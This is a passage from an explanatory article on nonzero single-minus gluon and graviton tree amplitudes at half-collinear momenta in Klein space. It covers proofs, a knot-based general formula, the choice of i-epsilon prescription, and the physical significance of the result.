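The formula satisfies the soft theorem for gluon $n$. Momentum conservation gives $[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_2+\cdots+\tilde\lambda_{n-1}]=[n1]$, so the last factor is $\frac12(\mathrm{sg}_{n-1,n}+\mathrm{sg}_{n1})$, which is the soft factor the theorem requires. As the energy of gluon $n$ goes to zero, the remaining factors become the formula for $n-1$ gluons. Guevara and colleagues report that the theorem also holds for every other outgoing gluon, though showing this takes more work. Gluon 1 cannot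 become soft by itself in this region, because $\omega_1$ balances the sum of all the others.

The preprint's separate expression for five gluons has a misprint in its last factor, which reads $\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{54}$. Reversing a bracket changes its sign, so this factor would always be zero, and the amplitude would vanish throughout the decay region. The general formula instead has $\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,234}$, which equals $\mathrm{sg}_{45}+\mathrm{sg}_{51}$ by momentum conservation. The expressions for four and six gluons end the same way, with $\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{41}$ and $\mathrm{sg}_{56}+\mathrm{sg}_{61}$.

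### Why the formula holds

The proof starts from the general recursion and its vertex factors $V$ and $\bar V$. For outgoing gluons with positive $\omega$, $V$ is nonzero only if every step in $\tilde z$ is in the opposite direction to the corresponding step in the averages.

That cannot happen. Suppose it did, and suppose that gluon 2 has a lower $\tilde z$ than the overall average $\bar z$. Then the average to the left of the first cut is lower than the average to the right, so $\tilde z$ must fall from gluon 2 to gluon 3. This keeps the average of the left group below $\bar z$ at the next cut, so $\tilde z$ must fall again. Repeating the argument puts every gluon below $\bar z$, which is impossible because $\bar z$ is their average. If gluon 2 starts above $\bar z$, the same argument applies with the inequalities reversed. Hence $V=0$.

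Guevara and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an identity for the weighted variance, which they do not write out. With $\Omega_L$ and $\Omega_R$ for the total $\omega$ of the left and right groups, $\tilde z_L$ and $\tilde z_R$ for their averages, and $\Omega=\Omega_L+\Omega_R$, it is

$$\sum_{a=2}^{n}\omega_a(\tilde z_a-\bar z)^2=\sum_{m=2}^{n-1}\frac{\Omega_L\Omega_R}{\Omega}\,(\tilde z_R-\tilde z_L)(\tilde z_{m+1}-\tilde z_m).$$

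The left-hand side is positive unless all the $\tilde z_a$ are equal, so at least one term on the right is positive, and at that cut the two steps agree. For the order $0,1,3,6$, the identity gives $21=2.5+8+10.5$. For $0,3,1,6$, it gives $21=7.5-4+17.5$, where the negative term corresponds to the cut that makes the amplitude vanish. The preprint interprets the vanishing of $V$ as a causality condition and compares it with the largest-time equation, a result from time-ordered perturbation theory.

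The argument works just as well for blocks of gluons. A block of outgoing gluons has a positive total $\omega$ and an average $\tilde z$, and the proof used nothing else. So $V$ vanishes for every division of neighbouring outgoing gluons into two or more blocks. Every term in the recursion for a preamplitude of three or more gluons contains such a $V$, so these preamplitudes are all zero. The preamplitude of two gluons is zero by definition. The only partition left in the sum for the amplitude is the one in which every gluon is a block by itself, and

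$$A_{1\cdots n}=-(V-\bar V)_{2\cdots n}=\bar V_{2\cdots n}.$$

All that remains is to rewrite $\bar V$. Momentum conservation replaces the total spinor of the right group with $-\tilde\lambda_1-\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m}$, and since the bracket of $\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m}$ with itself is zero,

$$[\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m},\tilde\lambda_{m+1\cdots n}]=[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m}].$$

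Each factor of $\bar V$ is then

$$\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\,\Theta\!\left(\frac{[\tilde\lambda_1,\tilde\lambda_{2\cdots m}]}{[m,m+1]}\right)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\big(1+\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}\,\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{m,m+1}+\mathrm{sg}_{1,2\cdots m}\big),$$

and the product of these factors is the formula.

### Where the formula stops

The formula singles out gluon 1, but relabelling extends it to the regions where some other gluon $k$ is the only one with negative $\omega$. For four gluons, these regions cover everything except the walls. This is because, when the four vectors $\tilde\lambda_i$ are ordered by direction, the first and third are less than 180° apart, going round one way or the other, so they and the vector between them fit on one side of a line. The fourth must then be on the other side.

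With five or more gluons, some momenta lie outside all of these regions. Suppose the five $\tilde\lambda_i$ have equal length and point in directions 72° apart. No line through the origin has more than three of them on one side, so in every frame at least two gluons come in and at least two go out. If the colour order follows the order of their directions, the vectors form a regular pentagon and the stripped amplitude is $\pm1$. In another colour order they form the five-pointed star of the previous section, and the stripped amplitude is $\pm2$, which cannot be a product of factors $\pm1$ and $0$.

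The preprint said that a later publication would give a longer general formula, and that a simpler one might exist even outside the decay region.

### A formula for the whole regime

The general formula began as a proposal from Black-Box-Arena, an automated AI research system. The proposal was incorrect, but Guevara, one of the preprint's five authors, kept its structure, corrected the details and worked out an interpretation in terms of knots. His derivation relies on how the amplitude changes from chamber to chamber. Listing the values for every chamber is infeasible for large $n$. Even when he counts chambers that differ only by a cyclic relabelling as one, he finds 24 for five gluons, 209 for six and 3,424 for seven.

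These chambers are larger than they appear from the explicit formulas. A sign in those formulas changes whenever three corners of the polygon fall on one straight line. But if a corner only meets the extension of a distant side beyond its end, the amplitude does not change, so there is no real wall there.

Where the amplitude does jump, smaller amplitudes fix the size of the jump:

- If a corner crosses a side that it does not belong to, the polygon pinches into two smaller polygons at that moment. The jump is the product of their stripped amplitudes, up to a sign.
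- If a corner straightens out and then bends the other way, the jump is the amplitude of the polygon without that corner. For a quadrilateral this leaves a triangle, whose amplitude is $\pm1$.
- If two neighbouring sides fold back on each other and open into a small loop, the soft theorem gives the jump. It is again the amplitude with one gluon fewer, up to a sign.

The first rule is the counterpart of how ordinary tree amplitudes factorise at a pole, except that here the product of two smaller amplitudes gives the size of a jump.

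These rules determine the amplitude for every polygon from its value for a triangle, when combined with the behaviour under reversal and the requirement that nothing changes when three sides pass through a common point. Any formula that obeys the same rules and gives the right value for a triangle must therefore be correct, and Guevara argues that his meets these conditions. He also uses a proof by Brandhuber and colleagues that the stripped amplitude is invariant under dual conformal transformations, which can change the polygon's lengths and angles but preserve the way it turns.

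The formula involves cutting the polygon where it crosses itself. At a crossing, one can reconnect the two strands so that both keep their direction, and the polygon then splits into two closed pieces. Let $S$ be a set of crossings that splits it into $|S|+1$ pieces in this way, and keep only the sets for which every piece turns always left or always right. The empty set, which leaves the polygon whole, is allowed too. If $\ell$ is the number of left turns in the original polygon,

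$$A_{1\cdots n}=(-1)^{\ell}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S|}\prod_{Q}c(Q),$$

where $Q$ runs over the pieces and $c(Q)$ is an integer that comes from a knot. To get the knot, one lifts the piece $Q$ out of the plane so that one strand passes over the other at each crossing, according to a fixed rule. Every knot has a HOMFLY-PT polynomial in two variables, $a$ and $z$, which stays the same however one deforms the knot. If $Q$ has $m$ crossings and makes $r$ full turns, $c(Q)$ is the coefficient of $a^{1-m-|r|}z^0$ in this polynomial. For a piece that does not cross itself the knot is a plain loop, and $c(Q)=1$.

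For example, a convex quadrilateral has no crossings and turns only one way, so the only term is the empty set, with $\ell=0$ or $4$, and the amplitude is $+1$. A quadrilateral with a dent turns both ways and has no crossing to cut, so there are no terms and the amplitude is 0. A bow tie has $\ell=2$, and cutting it at its crossing gives two triangles, so the amplitude is $-1$. These values match the sign formula.

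In the decay region the formula has at most one term. If the path of outgoing gluons crosses the return line $k$ times, it must be cut at all $k$ crossings for each piece to turn in only one direction. The amplitude is $(-1)^{\ell+k}$ if every piece then turns in only one direction, and zero otherwise. Each hanging cable or arch in the earlier picture is one of these pieces.

In a five-pointed star, by contrast, any cut leaves a piece that turns both ways, so only the uncut star counts. Its knot has $c(Q)=-2$, and an anticlockwise star has $\ell=5$, which gives the amplitude $+2$. Larger stars of the same kind, with $n=2r+1$ corners and $r$ full turns, produce larger values:

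| Gluons | Full turns | Stripped amplitude (anticlockwise star) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $-1$ |
| 5 | 2 | $2$ |
| 7 | 3 | $-5$ |
| 9 | 4 | $14$ |

Apart from the signs, these are the Catalan numbers, which count, among other things, the planar tree diagrams with only three-line vertices. Guevara also derives them from the preprint's recursion, without any knots. For a star, $V$ is 1 for an odd number of odd-sized blocks and 0 for an even number. If $G(t)$ is the power series whose coefficients are the preamplitudes of $1,3,5,\ldots$ gluons, the recursion becomes

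$$G=1-\frac{tG^3}{1-tG^2},$$

which simplifies to $tG^2+G=1$. The solution is $G=1-t+2t^2-5t^3+\cdots$, and combining pairs of these preamplitudes gives the values in the table. They grow roughly as $4^r$, so the stripped amplitude has no upper limit that holds for all $n$. Guevara conjectures that for odd $n$ no polygon exceeds the star, and has checked this exhaustively up to nine gluons.

His original proof of the general formula had a gap. The proof assumed that the sum over cuts stays the same when three sides pass through a common point, but for one way of orienting the sides he had checked this only up to nine gluons, not proved it. The revised version adds a second proof, found by OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra, that does not rely on the rules for crossing walls. It subtracts the contributions of each polygon's smaller pieces from the polygon's amplitude, and uses the recursion to show that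 the remainder is $(-1)^{\ell}c(Q)$ if the polygon turns one way and zero if it does not. Undoing the subtraction gives the formula. This proof has also been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

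## In what sense is the amplitude nonzero?

The single-minus tree amplitude for four or more gluons is zero as an ordinary function of the momenta. It is nonzero only as a distribution, in Klein space and with a suitable $i\epsilon$ prescription. Among physicists who agree on the calculation, some therefore say the textbook claim that the amplitude vanishes was too strong, while others say it is correct within limits that were seldom stated.

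### Functions and distributions

Unlike a function, a distribution such as $\delta(x)$ need not have a value at each point. It only has to give a definite result when multiplied by a smooth function and integrated. As a function, the amplitude has no value on half-collinear momenta, because the propagators are infinite there.

Wave packets show what the difference amounts to. A particle with a finite position spread has a range of momenta, so the amplitude for an actual state is an integral over that range. For four gluons, let $x=\langle12\rangle$ measure the distance from the half-collinear regime, and suppose that $x$ has a Gaussian distribution of width $\sigma$ around $x_0$. With the delta function normalised to $2\pi$, as before, a term $\delta(x)$ in the amplitude contributes

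$$\int dx\,\frac{e^{-(x-x_0)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\delta(x)=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\sigma}\,e^{-x_0^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

For $\sigma=0.1$, this is about 25 if the packet is centred on the regime and about $5\times10^{-21}$ if it is centred at $x_0=1$. A function that was zero everywhere except for a finite value at $x=0$ would contribute nothing in either case.

The best argument that the old statement was wrong is that the Feynman rules produce the delta functions with no assumption beyond the usual $i\epsilon$, and dropping them changes the answer for some wave packets in Klein space. A theorem that the amplitude vanishes for all momenta is then false in that spacetime. Guevara and colleagues make this point in their title, and OpenAI called the textbook conclusion "too strong".

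Terms of this kind can also determine whether a symmetry holds. In *Scattering Amplitudes and BCFW Recursion in Twistor Space* (2009), Mason and Skinner studied the three-particle MHV amplitude under conformal transformations, which preserve angles but not lengths. They found that the amplitude is invariant except where all three $\lambda$ spinors are proportional, and that a momentum-space calculation would miss this exception unless it handled the singular terms there carefully. Brandhuber and colleagues conclude more generally that a claim about the symmetries of scattering amplitudes is incomplete if it leaves out the distributional terms.

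The case for the old statement starts from the usual definition of a tree amplitude as a rational function of the spinors. Brandhuber and colleagues, who accept the new result, write that the equation $A_n(1^-,2^+,\ldots,n^+)=0$ "holds literally in complex kinematics", and that the amplitudes also vanish identically in a spacetime with one time direction. In their account, the part that survives in Klein space is entirely distributional. Miller also keeps the zero in his table, and mentions the exception only in a footnote and a short paragraph about a "loophole".

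Physicists can also still use the zero for its original purpose. Later in his notes, Miller uses it to show that one-loop all-plus amplitudes are rational functions. A branch cut in such an amplitude would require two tree amplitudes, one on each side of the loop, to both be nonzero. Either both are single-minus, or one is MHV and the other is all-plus, so the product vanishes. Neither this argument nor any collider calculation depends on half-collinear momenta in Klein space.

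The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. In their graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues themselves write that the loophole permits "nontrivial distributional support". Nobody in this exchange disputes that the amplitude is zero at generic momenta, or that delta functions appear in Klein space with the Feynman prescription. The older texts left out a condition that matters only to someone who works in Klein space and keeps the $i\epsilon$. OpenAI's announcement claims more than the preprint supports when it opens by saying that an unexpected type of particle interaction "can in fact arise under specific conditions". It does not mention that these conditions require a second direction of time.

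### The same kind of term in other amplitudes

MHV amplitudes have delta-function terms too, as mentioned earlier, and an explicit formula shows where they occur. Guevara and colleagues write the MHV amplitude with the $i\epsilon$ included, where gluons $r$ and $s$ have negative helicity and $\lambda_i=(1,z_i)$, as

$$\mathcal A_n^{\rm MHV}=i\,\langle rs\rangle^4\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\langle k,k+1\rangle+i\epsilon\,\mathrm{sg}_{k,k+1}}\;\delta^4\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

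Away from momenta where one of the brackets in the denominator vanishes, this is the Parke–Taylor formula. But each factor also contains a delta function. For five gluons, with gluons 1 and 2 negative, the factor for gluons 3 and 4 gives the term

$$-\frac i2\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}\,\delta(\langle34\rangle)\,\frac{\langle12\rangle^3}{\langle23\rangle\langle45\rangle\langle51\rangle},$$

apart from the factor $i$ and momentum conservation. Textbooks leave this term out for the same reason that they leave out the single-minus amplitude.

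Brandhuber and colleagues place the MHV terms at half-collinear momenta, but these terms are not exactly analogous to the single-minus case. If every angle bracket is multiplied by $t$, the Parke–Taylor formula scales as $t^{4-n}$. A term that exists only where all the angle brackets vanish needs $n-3$ delta functions beyond momentum conservation, so it would scale as $t^{3-n}$. An MHV amplitude therefore cannot contain such a term. Its delta functions require only some of the brackets to vanish. In the example above, gluons 3 and 4 have proportional $\lambda$ spinors and the other three gluons are unrestricted.

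Physicists had also noticed before 2026 that standard statements about amplitudes exclude singular terms by convention. Arkani-Hamed, Cachazo and colleagues (2009), in *The S-Matrix in Twistor Space*, transformed amplitudes from Klein space to twistor space and looked for three-gluon amplitudes with the right scaling. The simplest candidate was the constant 1. In momentum space it corresponds to

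$$\delta^2(\lambda_1)\,\delta^2(\lambda_2)\,\delta^2(\tilde\lambda_3),$$

which is zero unless all three momenta vanish. It conserves momentum and has the correct helicities. They concluded that the usual claim, that symmetry alone fixes the three-particle amplitude, tacitly assumes that such terms are absent. At tree level they set the term aside as not what they were after. In their loop calculations, though, objects of this type were the entire answer: the one-loop four-particle amplitudes vanished at generic momenta but were equal to 1 or 0 in twistor space.

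### Why the BCFW recursion misses these terms

The recursion of Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten, known as BCFW, cannot detect the single-minus amplitude, because the poles it relies on disappear on half-collinear momenta. A short calculation shows how. The method picks two gluons $i$ and $j$ and shifts their spinors by a parameter $\tau$:

$$\lambda_i\to\lambda_i+\tau\lambda_j,\qquad \tilde\lambda_j\to\tilde\lambda_j-\tau\tilde\lambda_i .$$

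This leaves the total momentum unchanged and keeps both gluons massless. Now take an internal line that separates $i$ from $j$, and let $L$ be the group of gluons on the side of $i$. The square of the momentum $P$ along the line becomes

$$P(\tau)^2=P^2+\tau\sum_{k\in L}\langle kj\rangle[ki].$$

For generic momenta this vanishes at exactly one value of $\tau$, which gives the pole that the recursion uses.

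On half-collinear momenta, $P^2$ and every $\langle kj\rangle$ are zero, so $P(\tau)^2$ vanishes for all $\tau$ and there is no isolated pole. Taking a limit from generic momenta does not help. The recursion correctly gives zero at every nearby generic momentum, so the limit is zero whether or not the amplitude has a delta function at the half-collinear momenta.

The Klein-space versions of BCFW by Arkani-Hamed and colleagues and by Mason and Skinner have the same limitation, although they integrate over real values of the shift parameter and so do need a prescription for its pole. Mason and Skinner remarked that the choice of prescription makes no difference at tree level, because the momentum-conserving delta functions fix the parameter. This is true at generic momenta, but on half-collinear momenta the internal line is on shell for every value of the parameter, so the delta functions do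 not fix it.

### Complex momenta

The preprint is inconsistent about complex momenta. In the abstract, Guevara and colleagues describe the amplitudes as nonvanishing for half-collinear configurations "existing in Klein space or for complexified momenta". In a footnote, they say more cautiously that they "believe" the amplitudes also exist for complex momenta and would like to understand the continuation. Both passages remain in the second version. Brandhuber and colleagues hold instead that the amplitudes literally vanish at complex momenta, and they maintain this in the third version of their paper.

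What is at stake is the meaning of $\delta(\langle12\rangle)$ when $\langle12\rangle$ is a complex number. In Klein space the delta function appears because $1/x$ is too singular to integrate across $x=0$ on the real line. The integral of $1/|x|$ diverges there, so one needs a rule such as the $i\epsilon$, and different rules can differ by a multiple of $\delta(x)$. A complex variable $w$ ranges over a plane, where the singularity is milder. Over a disc of radius $R$,

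$$\int\frac{d^2w}{|w|}=\int_0^R\frac{2\pi r\,dr}{r}=2\pi R .$$

The integral of $1/w$ over a small disc around $w=0$ in the complex plane is finite, so $1/w$ needs no extra prescription to define it there. The two fractions in the four-gluon amplitude cancel at every generic complex momentum, and since each is integrable, their sum has no contribution concentrated at the exceptional points.

The same reasoning explains why the $i\epsilon$ has no such effect in ordinary spacetime. There $[12]$ is the complex conjugate of $\langle12\rangle$ up to a sign, so dividing the numerator $[12]$ by the propagator's denominator gives $1/\langle12\rangle$. In this case $\langle12\rangle$ ranges over the complex plane, whereas in Klein space it is real.

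The signs in the stripped amplitude also prevent the formula from simply carrying over to complex momenta. For real momenta, the condition $[12]=0$ separates a region where $[12]$ is positive from one where it is negative. For complex momenta, one can go around $[12]=0$ without touching it. A quantity that is constant away from such points would then have to take the same value everywhere, but the four-gluon stripped amplitude takes the values $+1$, $0$ and $-1$.

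One could instead replace each $\delta(x)$ with $1/x$ and an instruction to take the residue at $x=0$, which means integrating around a small circle. This is a common substitute for a delta function in complex variables. In the two-term identity behind the four-gluon amplitude, the factor for momentum conservation then becomes $1/(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)$, and the whole expression is

$$\frac{1}{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}\left(\frac{a_1}{b_2}+\frac{a_2}{b_1}\right)=\frac{1}{b_1b_2}.$$

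The pole at $a_1b_1+a_2b_2=0$ has cancelled, so the residue there is zero, in agreement with Brandhuber and colleagues. Integrating around small circles in $b_1$ and $b_2$ instead gives a nonzero result, but that contour no longer imposes momentum conservation first, and no one has given a reason to prefer it.

The preprint's abstract is correct on one reading. A momentum in Klein space is also a complex momentum in Minkowski space with an imaginary component $p_y$, so the amplitude exists for the complex momenta that form a copy of Klein space. A stronger claim would need a definition of the amplitude for general complex momenta, including a choice of contour, that reproduces the known result on the real momenta of Klein space. A nonzero four-gluon amplitude under such a definition would settle the matter in favour of Guevara and colleagues. Until then, the better-supported position is that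 the amplitude vanishes at complex momenta.

### Which $i\epsilon$ prescription?

Guevara and colleagues use the Feynman propagator $1/(p^2+i\epsilon)$ throughout, and note that others have considered different prescriptions in Klein space. The work they cite for this is the 2009 paper by Arkani-Hamed and colleagues, which uses the average

$$\frac{1}{p^2}\to\frac12\left(\frac{1}{p^2+i\epsilon}+\frac{1}{p^2-i\epsilon}\right).$$

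The delta functions in the two terms have opposite signs and cancel, leaving only the principal value. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues chose the principal value so that amplitudes in twistor space would scale simply when one multiplies a spinor by any real number, including negative numbers.

Mason and Skinner gave a more physical argument for the same choice. In Minkowski space, the Feynman prescription makes positive-energy particles travel towards the future, which keeps the vacuum stable. Klein space has no distinction between past and future, so this reason does not apply there. They called the average "the natural choice". Skinner also co-wrote the February 2026 preprint, which uses the Feynman propagator.

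Serrani and Skvortsov's calculation implies that the four-gluon amplitude vanishes even on half-collinear momenta if the propagators are pure principal values. However, the five-gluon case shows that the effect is not wholly an artefact of the Feynman prescription.

One can see this by repeating the proof of the master identity. With principal values, each step function $\Theta(\gamma a_i-t_i)$ becomes half a sign function, $\frac12\,\mathrm{sg}(\gamma a_i-t_i)$. Its derivative is the same, so the rest of the proof goes through, and the bracket on the right-hand side becomes

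$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sg}\,a_i-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sg}\,a_i\right).$$

For an even number of terms this is zero. For an odd number it is $2^{1-n}$ times the product of all the signs. The four-gluon amplitude uses the identity with two terms and vanishes. With three terms, $\frac14\,\mathrm{sg}(a_1a_2a_3)$ remains, which is the contribution from products of principal values. In the eight-term formula for five gluons, the three terms that come from such products therefore survive:

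$$\tfrac14\big[\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{12,34}-\mathrm{sg}_{51}\mathrm{sg}_{2,34}\mathrm{sg}_{23,4}-\mathrm{sg}_{45}\mathrm{sg}_{1,23}\mathrm{sg}_{12,3}\big].$$

With this prescription, the five-gluon amplitude is a sum of three terms, each equal to $\pm\frac14$. The sum is always $\pm\frac14$ or $\pm\frac34$, so the amplitude is nonzero in every chamber but never an integer.

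This outcome also counts against the principal value as a rule for these amplitudes. Weinberg's theorem requires the five-gluon amplitude to become a multiple of the four-gluon amplitude when one gluon becomes soft. The theorem fails with principal values, because the four-gluon amplitude is then zero and the five-gluon amplitude is not, but it holds with the Feynman prescription. The Feynman propagator also depends only on $p^2$, so it respects all the symmetries of Klein space and requires no choice of time direction. These are good reasons to prefer the Feynman prescription, but they concern mathematical consistency, and no experiment in Klein space can decide the question.

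The table collects the values for each setting. In the last two rows the numbers are stripped amplitudes, which multiply the delta functions.

| Setting | Four gluons | Five gluons |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski space, real momenta | 0 | 0 |
| Complex momenta, as a meromorphic function | 0 | 0 |
| Klein space, generic momenta | 0 | 0 |
| Klein space, half-collinear, Feynman prescription | $-1$, 0 or 1 | an integer from $-2$ to 2 |
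| Klein space, half-collinear, principal values | 0 | $\pm\frac14$ or $\pm\frac34$ |

### Does it matter if the momenta are so special?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the half-collinear regime lies outside our spacetime and has measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen momenta would never fall in it.

The weaker half of the objection is that the amplitude is nonzero only on a set of measure zero. Every amplitude contains $\delta^4(p_1+\cdots+p_n)$ and is therefore zero for almost all sets of momenta, but no one calls amplitudes trivial for that reason. Additional delta functions are not unusual either. In ordinary spacetime, when three particles scatter into three, an internal line can go on shell, and the propagator then has a delta-function part. This part contributes to a process in which two of the particles collide and one of the products travels some distance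 before it hits the third.

A more serious problem is that the regime lies outside our spacetime, where an amplitude loses its usual meaning. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues chose to work in Klein space, but wrote that physics there is "neither causal nor unitary in any standard sense". Unitarity makes probabilities add up to one. Without it, a nonzero amplitude does not imply that anything happens with some probability, and they saw "no good physical interpretation of tree amplitudes" there.

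The three-gluon amplitudes, which Brandhuber and colleagues cite in reply, show that an amplitude can be useful even without support in our spacetime. But the new amplitudes do not share the properties that made the three-gluon amplitudes useful.

With three gluons, the half-collinear momenta are one of the two complete families of solutions to momentum conservation, so imposing momentum conservation leaves no extra delta functions. The amplitude is then an ordinary function of complex momenta, which BCFW recursion can take as input. With four or more gluons, extra delta functions always remain, and BCFW recursion can neither produce the amplitude nor use it. The three-gluon amplitude also has no internal lines, so in momentum space it does not depend on a propagator prescription.

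The three-gluon amplitude is a starting point from which the theory's other tree amplitudes follow. The new amplitudes are instead consequences of the three-gluon vertex and the $i\epsilon$, so they add no independent data about the theory. If they prove important, it will have to be for another reason, such as a symmetry or a classical solution that one cannot describe correctly without them.

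## What does the result change in physics?

The result does not change any collider predictions. Half-collinear momenta with nonzero square brackets do not exist in Minkowski space, so the single-minus tree amplitudes in collider calculations are still zero. So far, the result affects theories that physicists study as simplified models, most directly self-dual Yang–Mills theory, whose only tree amplitudes are single-minus.

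### The puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory

A Yang–Mills field is self-dual if its field strength equals its own dual. In the language of electromagnetism, the magnetic field is then the electric field times $i$ or $-i$. (In Klein space the $i$ disappears and the fields can be real.) Such a field contains waves of one helicity only, and it solves the Yang–Mills equations automatically. Miller reduces the self-duality condition to one equation for a matrix-valued function $\Phi$:

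$$\Box\Phi+i\sqrt2\,g\,[\partial_u\Phi,\partial_w\Phi]=0 .$$

Here $\Box$ is the wave operator, and $u$ and $w$ are two of the four spacetime coordinates. Without the commutator, waves would pass through each other without interacting. Even with it, the equation is integrable. It has infinitely many symmetries, and twistor methods give exact solutions. The set of solutions is large and complicated.

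Tree diagrams should contain the same information as the classical equation. One can start from a few plane waves, insert them into the commutator, solve for the correction, and repeat. Serrani and Skvortsov note that this is essentially the Berends–Giele method. The term produced by waves $1,\ldots,n$ has momentum $P=p_1+\cdots+p_n$, its coefficient is the current $J(1,\ldots,n)$, and the source that drives it has strength $P^2J$. Apart from a polarisation factor, the amplitude is this strength at $P^2=0$, where the field can oscillate freely and the source drives it at resonance.

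According to the old theorem, three or more waves never produce a resonant source. Guevara and colleagues write in their gluon preprint that the classical solutions are "extremely nontrivial", yet the tree amplitudes were thought to stop at three gluons, which seem too few amplitudes to reproduce those solutions. They suggest that the new amplitudes "potentially" resolve this tension.

The suggestion is plausible because any sum of the momenta of half-collinear waves satisfies $P^2=0$. Every correction therefore has a resonant source unless the diagrams cancel, and the new amplitudes show that they often do not.

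The tree diagrams always contained the classical information. The currents are nonzero for any number of gluons, and with the last leg off shell they are the coefficients of the classical solution. The amplitudes keep only the resonant part, which seemed to contain no trace of the interaction. The half-collinear amplitudes supply some of that trace, but nobody has shown that it is enough to reconstruct the solutions. A convincing test would be to recover a known exact solution in Klein space from its incoming waves and the half-collinear amplitudes. The later papers on gravitons, supersymmetry, higher spins and anti-de Sitter space do not include such a test.

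### Gravitons

Gravity has the same puzzle. Roger Penrose solved classical self-dual gravity with twistor methods in the 1970s, while physicists sometimes stated that its tree amplitudes vanish for more than three gravitons. In their March 2026 graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues show that single-minus graviton amplitudes are nonzero for any number of gravitons on half-collinear momenta. The delta functions are the same as for gluons. The stripped amplitude, here called $M$, contains absolute values of brackets in place of their signs:

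$$M_{123}=\big|[12]\big|,\qquad M_{1234}=\tfrac12\Big(\big|[12][34]\big|+\big|[13][24]\big|+\big|[14][23]\big|\Big).$$

Gravitons have no colour order, so all three pairings appear and $M$ is the same for every order of the labels. It varies continuously with the momenta, whereas the gluon amplitude jumps between integers. It also cannot vanish for four gravitons unless all three products do. For the four half-collinear momenta used as an example in earlier sections, the products have absolute values 8, 3 and 5, so $M_{1234}=8$. (The largest product always equals the sum of the other two, so $M_{1234}$ is simply the largest.)

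The recursion for any number of gravitons closely follows the one for gluons. It sums over all ways to divide the plus gravitons into blocks, not only blocks of neighbours:

$$M_{1\cdots n}=-\sum_{\text{2 or more blocks}}(V-\bar V)\;\bar M_{S_1}\cdots\bar M_{S_m}.$$

The preamplitudes $\bar M_S$ follow the same rules as for gluons, except that here too the blocks need not consist of neighbours.

The vertex factor is where gravity becomes more complicated. For gluons, the blocks form a single chain in colour order. For gravitons, one has to sum over every tree $T$ that connects the blocks, whose total spinors are $K_1,\ldots,K_m$:

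$$V=\sum_{T}\ \prod_{(u,v)\in T}\big|[K_uK_v]\big|\;\Theta\!\left(-\frac{[K_L,K_R]}{[K_uK_v]}\right).$$

Removing the link between blocks $u$ and $v$ splits the tree into two parts. $K_L$ is the total spinor of the part that contains $u$, and $K_R$ is that of the part that contains $v$. As before, $\bar V$ has the opposite sign inside the step function. The nodes of these trees are blocks of gravitons, and a node can have any number of links, so the trees are not Feynman diagrams.

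Three nodes can form 3 different trees, four nodes 16, and five nodes 125. Writing out the vertex factors therefore gives 44 terms for the five-graviton amplitude, compared with 4 in the corresponding gluon formula. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives an explicit formula for $M$, which sums over all ways to group the gravitons into blocks, the blocks into larger blocks, and so on. The number of terms grows exponentially, and Guevara and colleagues leave any simplification to future work.

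### A simple product for decaying gravitons

As with gluons, the formula simplifies when one particle comes in and all the others go out. Gravity needs a further condition: exactly one outgoing graviton, the outlier, must have a $\tilde z$ above the weighted average of the outgoing values. The stripped amplitude is then a product with one factor for each outgoing graviton except the outlier:

$$M_{1\cdots n}=\prod_a S_a,\qquad S_a=\tfrac12\sum_{j}\big|[aj]\big| .$$

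$S_a$ is the soft factor of graviton $a$. In the numerical example, the outgoing gravitons 2, 3 and 4 have $\tilde z=0$, $1$ and $3$, with an average of 4/3, so graviton 4 is the outlier. The other two have soft factors

$$S_2=\tfrac12(4+1+3)=4,\qquad S_3=\tfrac12(1+1+2)=2,$$

and their product is 8, as the general formula requires.

The proof begins like the one for gluons. $V$ vanishes for outgoing particles, so the only remaining term is $\bar V$ with every graviton in its own block. The outlier condition then selects the trees in which each graviton, apart from the outlier, has exactly one link to a graviton with higher $\tilde z$. These links can be chosen independently, so the sum over trees becomes a product of sums. In the example, graviton 2 can link to 3 or 4 and graviton 3 only to 4, which gives $(1+3)\times2=8$. Without the outlier condition, whether a link is allowed depends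 on the shape of the whole tree, so the sum does not factor.

### An infinite symmetry as a shortcut

Guevara and colleagues also obtain the product formula from a symmetry. Penrose's solutions of self-dual gravity follow from the action of an infinite-dimensional symmetry, $\mathcal Lw_{1+\infty}$, on empty spacetime. The same symmetry acts in Einstein gravity, where it leads to a series of soft theorems. For amplitudes with two minus gravitons, earlier work had shown that these theorems build each amplitude from the one with one graviton fewer. For single-minus amplitudes, the corresponding rule is

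$$M_{1\cdots n}=\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq s}\big|[si]\big|\;M^{(i)},$$

where $M^{(i)}$ is the amplitude without graviton $s$, after adding $\tilde\lambda_s$ to $\tilde\lambda_i$. If we remove graviton 2 from the numerical example, the three-graviton amplitudes on the right are 2, 5 and 1 for $i=1$, 3 and 4. The rule gives $\frac12(4\cdot2+1\cdot5+3\cdot1)=8$, the correct value.

This derivation assumes that the soft theorems for two minus gravitons also hold for one. It also assumes that $M$ is analytic throughout each chamber, so that a result for a graviton of very low energy extends to higher energies. The product formula depends on neither assumption, because the recursion proves it separately. The claim that the symmetry determines the amplitudes in general remains unproved. Guevara and colleagues say that they do not know whether the method works outside the decay region.

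The symmetry generates Penrose's solutions from empty spacetime and the amplitudes from the three-graviton amplitude. This is only a parallel, since the graviton paper does not derive solutions from amplitudes or amplitudes from solutions.

### Supersymmetry

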